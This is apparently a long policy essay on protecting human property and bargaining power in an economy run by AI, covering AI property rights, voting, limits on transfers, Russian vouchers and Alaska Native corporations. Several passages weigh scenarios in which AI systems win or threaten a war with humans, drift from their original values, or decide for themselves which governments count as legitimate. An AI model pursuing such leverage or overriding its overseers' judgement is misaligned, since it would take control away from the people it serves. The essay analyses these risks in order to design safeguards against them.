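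Other cases, including one of Assadi's own, suggest that owners can take one group's property without losing their own titles. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land. Assadi argues that this harmed the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse. Yet settlers' titles remained secure enough for the American economy to grow.

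A footnote in Salib and Goldstein's article describes an even closer parallel. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Lenders could not recover their money once a borrower was in prison, so foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. The fear spread to other people's business, as Assadi's argument predicts, but it did not stop the Inquisition, and the people who ordered the seizures did not bear most of the cost.

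AIs might be better than inquisitors at recognising such costs. Assadi also argues that conflicts could divide along many lines, and that mixed groups of humans and AIs could oppose one another just as easily as humans could oppose AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a conflict between humans and AIs more likely, as slavery led to revolts against free people in general. His argument seems plausible while people and AIs work together, but once people do no work, they become much easier to tell apart from everyone else who matters to the economy.

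### A safer title to a smaller share

Giving AIs rights could make people's property rights more secure but also speed up the fall in the human share of wealth. As long as AI systems are only property, people own everything. Assadi told Filan that in his scheme people could own land, data centres and the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves. If AI systems made up 30 per cent of wealth when the law changed, the human share would immediately drop from 100 to 70 per cent. It would fall further if AIs then saved more of their income than people did.

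A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an online post about Salib and Goldstein's article, asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that people might keep an advantage in producing some goods, and that industries that depend on slow human work tend to take a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. This could keep people's wages up, but it leaves open who would own the capital.

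Peace does not guarantee humans a large share either. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting (half of the remaining 80), so it will accept any settlement that gives it more. If AIs instead have a 95 per cent chance of winning, they can expect 76 per cent from a war and humans only 4 per cent, so a peaceful settlement could leave humans with anything between 4 and 24 per cent. AIs that grew stronger could demand better terms without attacking.

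Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to slow this shift. AIs might not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. Assadi suggests that developers could keep a stake in what their AIs earn, or train AIs that willingly hand over their wages. Filan points out that if developers can train AIs to do that, they can probably train them to leave people alone, so property rights matter less for safety. Assadi answers that later generations of AIs may drift away from the values of the first.

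If the scheme worked, it would protect people's income better than their bargaining power. A human owner could count on her dividends and would never have to sell her house. But if people together owned 2 per cent of the economy, they could not cause much trouble for the owners of the other 98 per cent by withholding their share, unless it included something scarce.

### Votes as a substitute for wealth

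Votes are the best substitute available to people with little property, because voting power is spread far more equally than property. The poorer half of American households own very little of the country's wealth, but they have about half the votes if they turn out as often as everyone else. A vote is also inalienable in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, since the law forbids its holder to sell it. A weak bargaining agent can't trade it away, and no buyer can force the holder to give it up at an official price.

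Voting can also do much of what wealth does. Voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies, and Trammell and Ho note that this gives citizens some control over capital even if they own none of it. But that control reaches only firms that do business in the country, while someone who owns voting shares keeps her votes and dividends wherever the company moves.

But votes need enforcement just as property titles do. An election changes a government only if the losing side leaves office and officials obey the winners. Workers can strike if a government ignores them, but a strike has no force once their labour has no value. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Trammell and Ho mention, as an extreme case, a "kill switch" that would let citizens shut down machines they own. It would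 carry obvious dangers, but it would give people something to withhold besides labour.

Owners can sometimes keep their property without having a vote. Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. Few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefit of their business. Human owners who neither worked nor managed their capital might offer no such benefit, so they would need votes more than a foreign company does.

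Votes in turn depend on some people having money of their own. Opposition parties, newspapers and lawsuits over election rules cost money, and a voter who lives entirely on government payments takes a risk by opposing the government. Duvenaud adds that governments may forbid ordinary people's AI systems from helping to organise serious opposition. An independent fund could pay for other advisers but could not make a banned system legal. Modest savings spread across many voters, together with well-funded unions and civic groups, would probably do more to support elections than the same money in a few hands. Strong protection for every fortune would also protect the wealthiest, and Trammell and Ho warn that they could use their resources to gain undue political influence in an economy that runs on capital.

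Neither votes nor wealth would help people much against a government whose machines obeyed it and ignored the courts. Before that point, each can help defend the other, since voters can elect governments that protect savings, and people can use their savings to pay for a legal challenge to a stolen election. People will find it easiest to write protections for both into law while employers and armies still need their labour.

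## Rules for keeping wealth in human hands, and their costs

Developers and legislators could protect people's wealth from AI systems with rules that range from requiring permission to banning sales. The table compares five of these rules, from loosest to strictest.

| Rule | Forced purchase | Weak bargaining | Fraud and slanted advice | Holdings that grow too slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to every transfer an AI system starts | Prevents it | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
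| Loyal agents and cooling-off periods | No effect | Small effect | Reduces the losses | Small effect |
| A limit on total losses | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | No effect |
| A protected minimum stake | Protects the minimum | Protects the minimum | Protects the minimum | No effect, unless the minimum rises with total wealth |
| Shares that nobody can sell | Prevents it for those shares | Prevents it for those shares | Prevents it for those shares | No effect |

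None of the five rules does much about the problem in the last column. Someone who owns only old companies, or who has to live on her savings, loses her share of total wealth even if she never makes a bad deal.

### Consent, loyalty and delay

If an AI system must get the owner's consent before it starts a transfer, the printer can again refuse to sell her $1.3 million business for $1.0 million. A pipeline company that already has the power to take land could get around a narrow version of this rule by having its AI system choose the land and the price and an employee sign the papers. A wider rule would cover every transfer an AI system proposes, prices or carries out, but it would also stop a highway department from using AI to plan a road unless lawmakers made an exception.

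Consent also takes time. At 30 seconds per approval, a household whose agent makes 40 purchases a week would spend 20 minutes a week approving them, and a user whose investment agent adjusts 500 holdings a month would spend more than four hours a month. Most people would give a standing permission instead, so the rule would mainly protect large and rare deals, such as the sale of a house. The rule also would not stop the printer from agreeing to a bad price.

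A duty of loyalty would deal with some of the bad advice by requiring an agent to act for its user and forbidding it to take payment from the other side. An investment assistant would have to tell its user that a fund manager will get the votes attached to her shares. But a loyal agent can still negotiate poorly, and someone has to pay for the service. A developer that now earns $5 from sellers on each of a user's 40 purchases a year would have to charge that user $200 a year to replace the income. People with little money might well prefer the free assistant.

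Cooling-off periods, during which a seller may cancel, work well for things whose value changes slowly. The printer could use two weeks to get a second opinion on her business, and the delay would do the buyer little harm. The same rule works badly for shares. Suppose a share costs $50 today and will be worth either $48 or $52 in a week. A seller with a week to change her mind will cancel if the price rises and let the sale stand if it falls. The buyer will therefore only get the share if it is worth $48, so he won't pay more than that.

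A delay could also help against fraud. If banks held large payments to new recipients for a day, some victims of imposter scams would have time to realise what was happening, but legitimate payments of this kind would also arrive a day late.

### Limits on total losses

Suppose a woman has $500,000, and no AI system may complete a deal that leaves her more than $2,000 poorer, according to an independent valuation of what she gives and gets. In one year, her AI agents make 50 deals and lose $1,500 on each. Every deal is within the limit, but she loses $75,000 in total, or 15 per cent of her wealth. An annual limit of 2 per cent of her wealth, or $10,000, would have stopped the losses at $9,000, because a seventh such deal would have exceeded it.

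The limit has to apply to each person's total losses. If it applied to each company's gains separately, 50 companies could each gain $1,500 from the same person without any of them reaching it.

Losses within a yearly limit can add up over a lifetime, just as losses within a per-deal limit can add up over a year. Someone who loses the full 2 per cent of her wealth every year will have lost about half of it after 34 years, ignoring growth. A lifetime limit would prevent that, but a person who used it up at 40 might then have trouble using AI agents at all.

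Individual limits also miss losses that only a group can suffer. Suppose 10,000 households each own $5,000 worth of shares in the local electricity company, and together they have 60 per cent of the votes. If they all sell to an AI-run buyer at a fair price, nobody loses any money, so no individual limit applies, but the households lose control of the company. A group limit would have to count votes as well as money. For example, it might let no more than 5 per cent of a company's votes pass from households to AI-run buyers in a year. Some households that wanted to sell would then have to wait.

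These limits need a record of everyone's dealings, which would be useful to thieves and to governments that want to watch their citizens. They also need an official valuation of each deal, with all the faults of official prices. The valuer would have to tell a bad deal from a gift to a daughter or a gamble on a friend's restaurant. A milder version would let someone who reached her limit keep making deals, but require her to get independent advice before each one.

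### A protected minimum stake

The fourth rule would bar AI systems from taking, buying or accepting as collateral the first part of anyone's savings, perhaps $36,000. In the earlier wage example, most of the bargaining power from savings came from the first small sums, so protecting a modest amount could preserve much of that power.

But savings give leverage because their owner can spend them. If she can never touch the $36,000, it won't help her turn down a bad job. If she can withdraw it all at once, a fraudster can persuade her to hand it over. One compromise is to release the money slowly. If she left her job, she could draw $3,000 a month for a year, and a fraudster who deceived her would get one month's payment before anyone noticed. The drawback is that she couldn't withdraw the whole sum if she needed it for an operation, and a bank might refuse to lend against money it could not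 seize.

A minimum stake does not protect anyone's power to control a company, and it gives nothing to people whose savings are below it. If the minimum is fixed in dollars and wealth per person grows by 10 per cent a year, it also loses half its value relative to the average in about seven years. A minimum that kept up with total wealth would need regular payments, most likely from taxes.

Somebody must choose the minimum amount, and a landlord and his tenants would probably choose different ones. Schnably criticises Radin for appealing to social consensus on such questions because he thinks the appeal hides conflicts over power. A developer who wrote a minimum into an AI system would be open to the same criticism.

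### Russian vouchers

The strictest rule bars owners from selling. Russia's voucher privatisation had no such rule. Between 1992 and 1994, the government issued vouchers that citizens could exchange for shares in state companies, invest through a fund or sell to anyone.

As the programme ended, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll in which 30 per cent of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 12 per cent had given them away and 12 per cent had done nothing with them. Only an estimated 46 per cent had invested them. The newspaper said the sellers had no faith in the scheme and preferred a few roubles at once to a gamble. A voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles and usually sold for $20 or less. Russia had about 148 million people, so at $20 a voucher, buyers could have acquired the vouchers of that 30 per cent for less than $900 million.

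Many of those who invested did badly too. Some gave their vouchers to unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the proceeds, and others waited for dividends that never came. The Moscow Times still thought it was too early to call the programme a failure, because investments take time to mature.

Control of the companies went mostly to insiders. Most companies chose a version of the scheme that let their managers and workers buy 51 per cent of the voting shares before outsiders could bid, and many managers then bought more shares from their workers. The legal scholars Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, who had supported rapid privatisation, later blamed its poor results partly on self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders. For example, a manager who owns 20 per cent of an oil company might sell its oil to his own trading firm for $1 million less than it is worth. He would lose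 $200,000 through his shares but gain $1 million through the firm, while the other shareholders would lose $800,000 even though they kept all their shares.

The investment funds could do little about this. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 of them for *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*. These made up 69 per cent of the funds by size and held shares in about 5,000 companies. The funds tried to get board seats and offer companies their services, but they had very poor access to information and could rarely replace managers. A Russian who put her voucher in an honest fund therefore still had little influence over the companies she partly owned.

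The free sale of vouchers explains only part of what went wrong in Russia. A ban would have stopped the 30 per cent of Russians who sold theirs, but not the managers who stripped assets from barely regulated companies. Russians also had no experience of owning shares, and many needed money urgently. Today's savers know more, and a loyal AI adviser could tell them what a share is worth. But people who had lost their wages to AI might need cash just as badly, and the buyers would have AI advisers too.

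### Alaska Native corporations

Alaska's Indigenous peoples had claimed land that the state and the oil industry wanted. The U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act* (ANCSA, 1971) extinguished those claims in return for $962.5 million and about 44 million acres. The money and land went to 12 new regional companies in Alaska and more than 200 new village companies. A thirteenth regional company, for Alaska Natives living elsewhere, received only money. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016) explains that qualifying villagers received 100 shares in a regional company and 100 in a village company. Only people alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol.

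The shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act* (Sillanpaa, 1992) describes a study drafted for the US government in 1984 on what might happen when the ban ended. Most of the shareholders surveyed said that they would sell only to relatives or other Natives, or would keep their shares until they died. But enough were willing to sell that, according to the study, the stock was unlikely to stay in Native hands unless no outsiders wanted it. Some companies might end up with a non-Native majority. Many Natives feared that if they lost the companies, they would lose the land as well.

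Before the ban ran out, Congress passed the *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988), which let each company's shareholders decide when to end the restrictions. Otherwise, the restrictions continue indefinitely. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands*, a board can generally put the question to a vote once every five years, or once every two years if shareholders petition for it. By 2016, according to Blair, no company had voted to make its shares saleable.

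Besides the restrictions on sales, holders cannot pledge their shares for a loan, and creditors cannot seize them, even in bankruptcy. A holder can give shares to close relatives such as a child, grandchild or niece, and a court can transfer them in a divorce. In both cases the new owner must be a Native or a descendant of one. Anyone can inherit shares, but a non-Native heir receives dividends without voting rights. Voting rights return if the shares later pass to a Native or a descendant of one.

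This last rule could be useful for AI. If shares lost their votes whenever a company without effective human control acquired them, people could sell to such a company without giving it power over the business. They would probably get a lower price, because the buyer would receive only the income. The rule would also require a reliable way to identify such companies, whereas the Alaskan companies began with a government list of eligible people.

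#### Holders who could not cash out

*Enrolled Bill H.R. 278* (Bryan, 1988), a memorandum by a lawyer on President Reagan's White House staff, opposed the extension and supported a recommendation from two government departments and the budget office that Reagan veto the bill. The 1971 law allowed shareholders to sell at fair value from 1991, and in Bryan's view the new bill broke that promise. Shareholders who needed money, or who thought the managers were incompetent, would have to keep shares they did not want. Bryan called such measures paternalistic attempts to "save the Natives from themselves", and argued that nobody would impose them on shareholders of ordinary companies.

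She also warned that courts might treat the extension as a taking of private property that the government would have to pay for, though government lawyers considered the question a close one. Alaskan politicians and various Native groups supported the bill, but officials suspected that some of this support came from the groups' boards and not their members. The House had passed the bill 397 to 9, and Reagan signed it.

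The law lets shareholders cash out in a few limited cases. Under the U.S. Code, a shareholder who votes to lift the ban and loses may sometimes demand payment for her shares. In 1995, the U.S. Congress let one regional company, Cook Inlet Region, buy back shares from its shareholders. These options give a shareholder cash without letting outsiders acquire her shares. But the company has to find the money, and she has no market price to help her judge whether its offer is fair.

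#### Results after forty years

After a bad start, the companies grew large. *The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act at 35* (Linxwiler, 2007) reports that the major ones had revenues of $4.47 billion in 2004 and paid $117.5 million in dividends. By 2010, the 12 Alaska-based regional companies alone had revenues of almost $8.2 billion, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Their combined net income was about $368 million, or roughly $3,300 for each of their 111,000 shareholders. Earnings varied widely between companies. Arctic Slope, which produces oil, earned about $14,800 per shareholder, while Sealaska earned about $700.

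The ban on sales only partly explains the companies' success, since some owned oil or minerals, and some earned much of their revenue from government contracts under a programme that gives them special advantages. The ban also prevented the companies from raising money by selling shares to outside investors. At least two went bankrupt and later recovered. The thirteenth regional company, which had no land, last elected directors in 2006 and had been insolvent since 2007. Alaska dissolved it in 2013.

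Its shareholders lost nearly everything even though they kept all their shares, like the bus company's shareholders in the earlier example. A ban on selling shares protects ownership of a company but doesn't protect the company's assets from its managers. It may even weaken discipline on managers, since no outsider can buy enough votes to replace a bad board. GAO found that the federal government had no role in checking whether the companies gave their shareholders the financial information the law requires.

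Shares that nobody can sell also create a problem for the next generation. Natives born after 1971 had no shares unless they inherited them or a company created new ones. By 2016 six regional companies had voted to issue shares to people born later. A company can make these shares end at the holder's death, without compensation, so that it can give them to someone else. This limits the number of shares and makes it harder for one family to accumulate votes.

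Russia and Alaska differed in far more than the right to sell, so neither history is a clean test. Together they suggest that poor people will often sell a claim they don't understand or trust, and that a ban on sales can keep such claims within a group for decades. A ban for all humans would be much more disruptive than one for 111,000 people. Alaska's companies could borrow from banks and trade with businesses that had ordinary shareholders. If nobody anywhere could sell shares, there would be no share prices, and new companies would struggle to raise money. A workable rule would probably cover only part of each person's holdings.

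### Basic income, public funds and basic capital

Rules that protect existing property don't help people who own none. Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the proceeds of an automated economy and rank them by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the companies and machines that produce the income.

Philanthropy ranks last, because people receive only what the owners choose to give. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, ranks just above it but gives people no control over capital beyond their votes. A sovereign wealth fund ranks higher because the state owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital ranks higher still, because each citizen owns shares directly and can vote and receive dividends without going through the state. Basic capital with "kill switches" on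 the machines ranks first.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking is only approximate. A public fund that holds 20 per cent of a company and votes as one block may influence it more than millions of citizens with a few shares each. But whoever runs the government controls that influence, so it helps citizens only while they can replace the government. Basic capital depends less on the government's goodwill, but each citizen has to know how to vote their shares or trust an adviser who does.

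In these terms, Russia's vouchers were basic capital that people could sell freely, while shares in Alaska's Native companies were basic capital that they couldn't. Trammell and Ho mention that a basic capital scheme could restrict sales, and that a basic income scheme could limit borrowing against future payments, as American Social Security already does. Without such limits, a lender could offer someone $50,000 today for her next 30 years of basic income payments, and she would have nothing to live on once she had spent it.

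They also take seriously the case for simply giving people cash. Anyone who wanted control could use it to buy voting shares or a farm, and anyone who trusted the next payment could spend it on something else. They give three reasons why a state might provide capital instead:

- People may save too little or invest badly, especially if they are used to living on wages.
- Widespread ownership may protect everyone from a few very rich owners, so a person who sells her shares also weakens her neighbours' position.
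- A large fund can invest in private companies, and organise shareholders' votes, more cheaply than millions of individuals can.

The best reason for restricting sales is the harm they can do to other people, because this argument doesn't assume that sellers misjudge their own interests. A woman may be right to sell her shares to pay for her son's education, but if a million others sell for equally good reasons, the buyers will control the companies that all of them depend on.

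The United States has started a small scheme that resembles basic capital. Under a tax law passed in 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Payments are due to begin in July 2026. The money must normally stay in funds of mostly American shares until the year the child turns 18. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. In Pellegrini's model, a sum of that size makes a worker noticeably more willing to risk changing jobs. The account will give the child almost no control over companies, because the fund managers will normally hold the votes.

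### Whether strong protection shields the rich

A rule that protects wealth mainly protects the people who have it. A ban on AI systems taking anyone's fungible property without consent would protect $20,000 for one person and $20 billion for another.

Although the rule is meant to preserve people's leverage, it could even hurt those with little property, because bargaining power depends on both sides. In the waiting game described earlier, a worker whose discount rate is three times her employer's gets a quarter of what they have to divide. If the government taxed the employer to give the worker savings, and this made the two equally patient, her share would rise to half. If strong property rights blocked the tax, her share would stay at a quarter and her employer would keep the stronger bargaining position.

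Weak protection for some fungible property already gives poorer people leverage. Rent control limits what a landlord can charge, so a tenant can refuse an increase without losing her home. Radin's ranking supports such laws, and Schnably, who criticises her theory in other ways, credits her with defending them against conservative economic critiques. An AI system that managed flats and treated every limit on rent as a taking of the landlord's property would undo that defence.

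Strong property rights can also be hard for later voters to change. When Congress extended the Alaskan sales ban, it tried to stop courts from awarding money to shareholders who objected. Bryan thought this would probably fail, because the Constitution itself requires compensation for a taking. Here, property rights were used against a measure meant to keep a poor group's wealth under its own control. If owners won a similar right to compensation for new taxes, a government that taxed them to spread ownership might have to compensate them, which would defeat the purpose.

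#### Protecting only the minimum

One reply is to protect a minimum stake and leave everything above it under ordinary law, so the government can tax the rest as it likes. With a minimum of $36,000, the strong protection would cover all of someone's $20,000 in savings but less than two millionths of a $20 billion fortune. This resolves most of the objection and protects the savings that matter most for refusing a bad job.

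It does so by giving up much of what strong protection was meant to achieve. A $36,000 minimum leaves pension funds, family businesses and strike funds exposed to forced purchase, although ordinary people depend on them for control rights and collective action. Lawmakers could add a separate minimum for pooled funds, such as $36,000 per member, which would let a union with 10,000 members protect $360 million. But a rich family might set up a fund with 10,000 nominal members, so the rule would also have to require proof that the members really controlled it.

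#### Binding AI systems but not taxation

Another reply takes the earlier distinction between private transfers and government action, which was drawn for company property, and applies it to all fungible property. The rule would stop an AI system from taking the billionaire's shares for a richer billionaire, but voters could still tax both.

The rich would still do better under this version than under a rule that let AI systems take their assets, but there is no reason to expect that such takings would benefit the poor. The rule also leaves the present distribution of wealth unchanged, so its fairness depends on whether governments use their power to tax.

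A harder problem is how an AI system would recognise a democratic tax. Suppose a government that has stopped holding fair elections orders the AI system that collects its taxes to take 60 per cent of everyone's savings. If the system obeys every order labelled a tax, the government can use the exception to evade the rule. If the system decides for itself which governments are democratic, it gains a veto over taxation, and a billionaire's lawyers will try to persuade it to use that veto.

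Narrower tests would leave less to the AI system's judgement. The system could collect a tax only under a published law that applies to everyone in the same position, that a court can review, and that the next legislature can repeal. It could also refuse to collect a tax that fell on human savings but spared companies that no human controlled. A 2 per cent tax on all fortunes above $50 million would pass these tests, while an order to seize one political opponent's bank account would fail. An unjust tax could still pass, and people would need working courts and elections to get rid of it.
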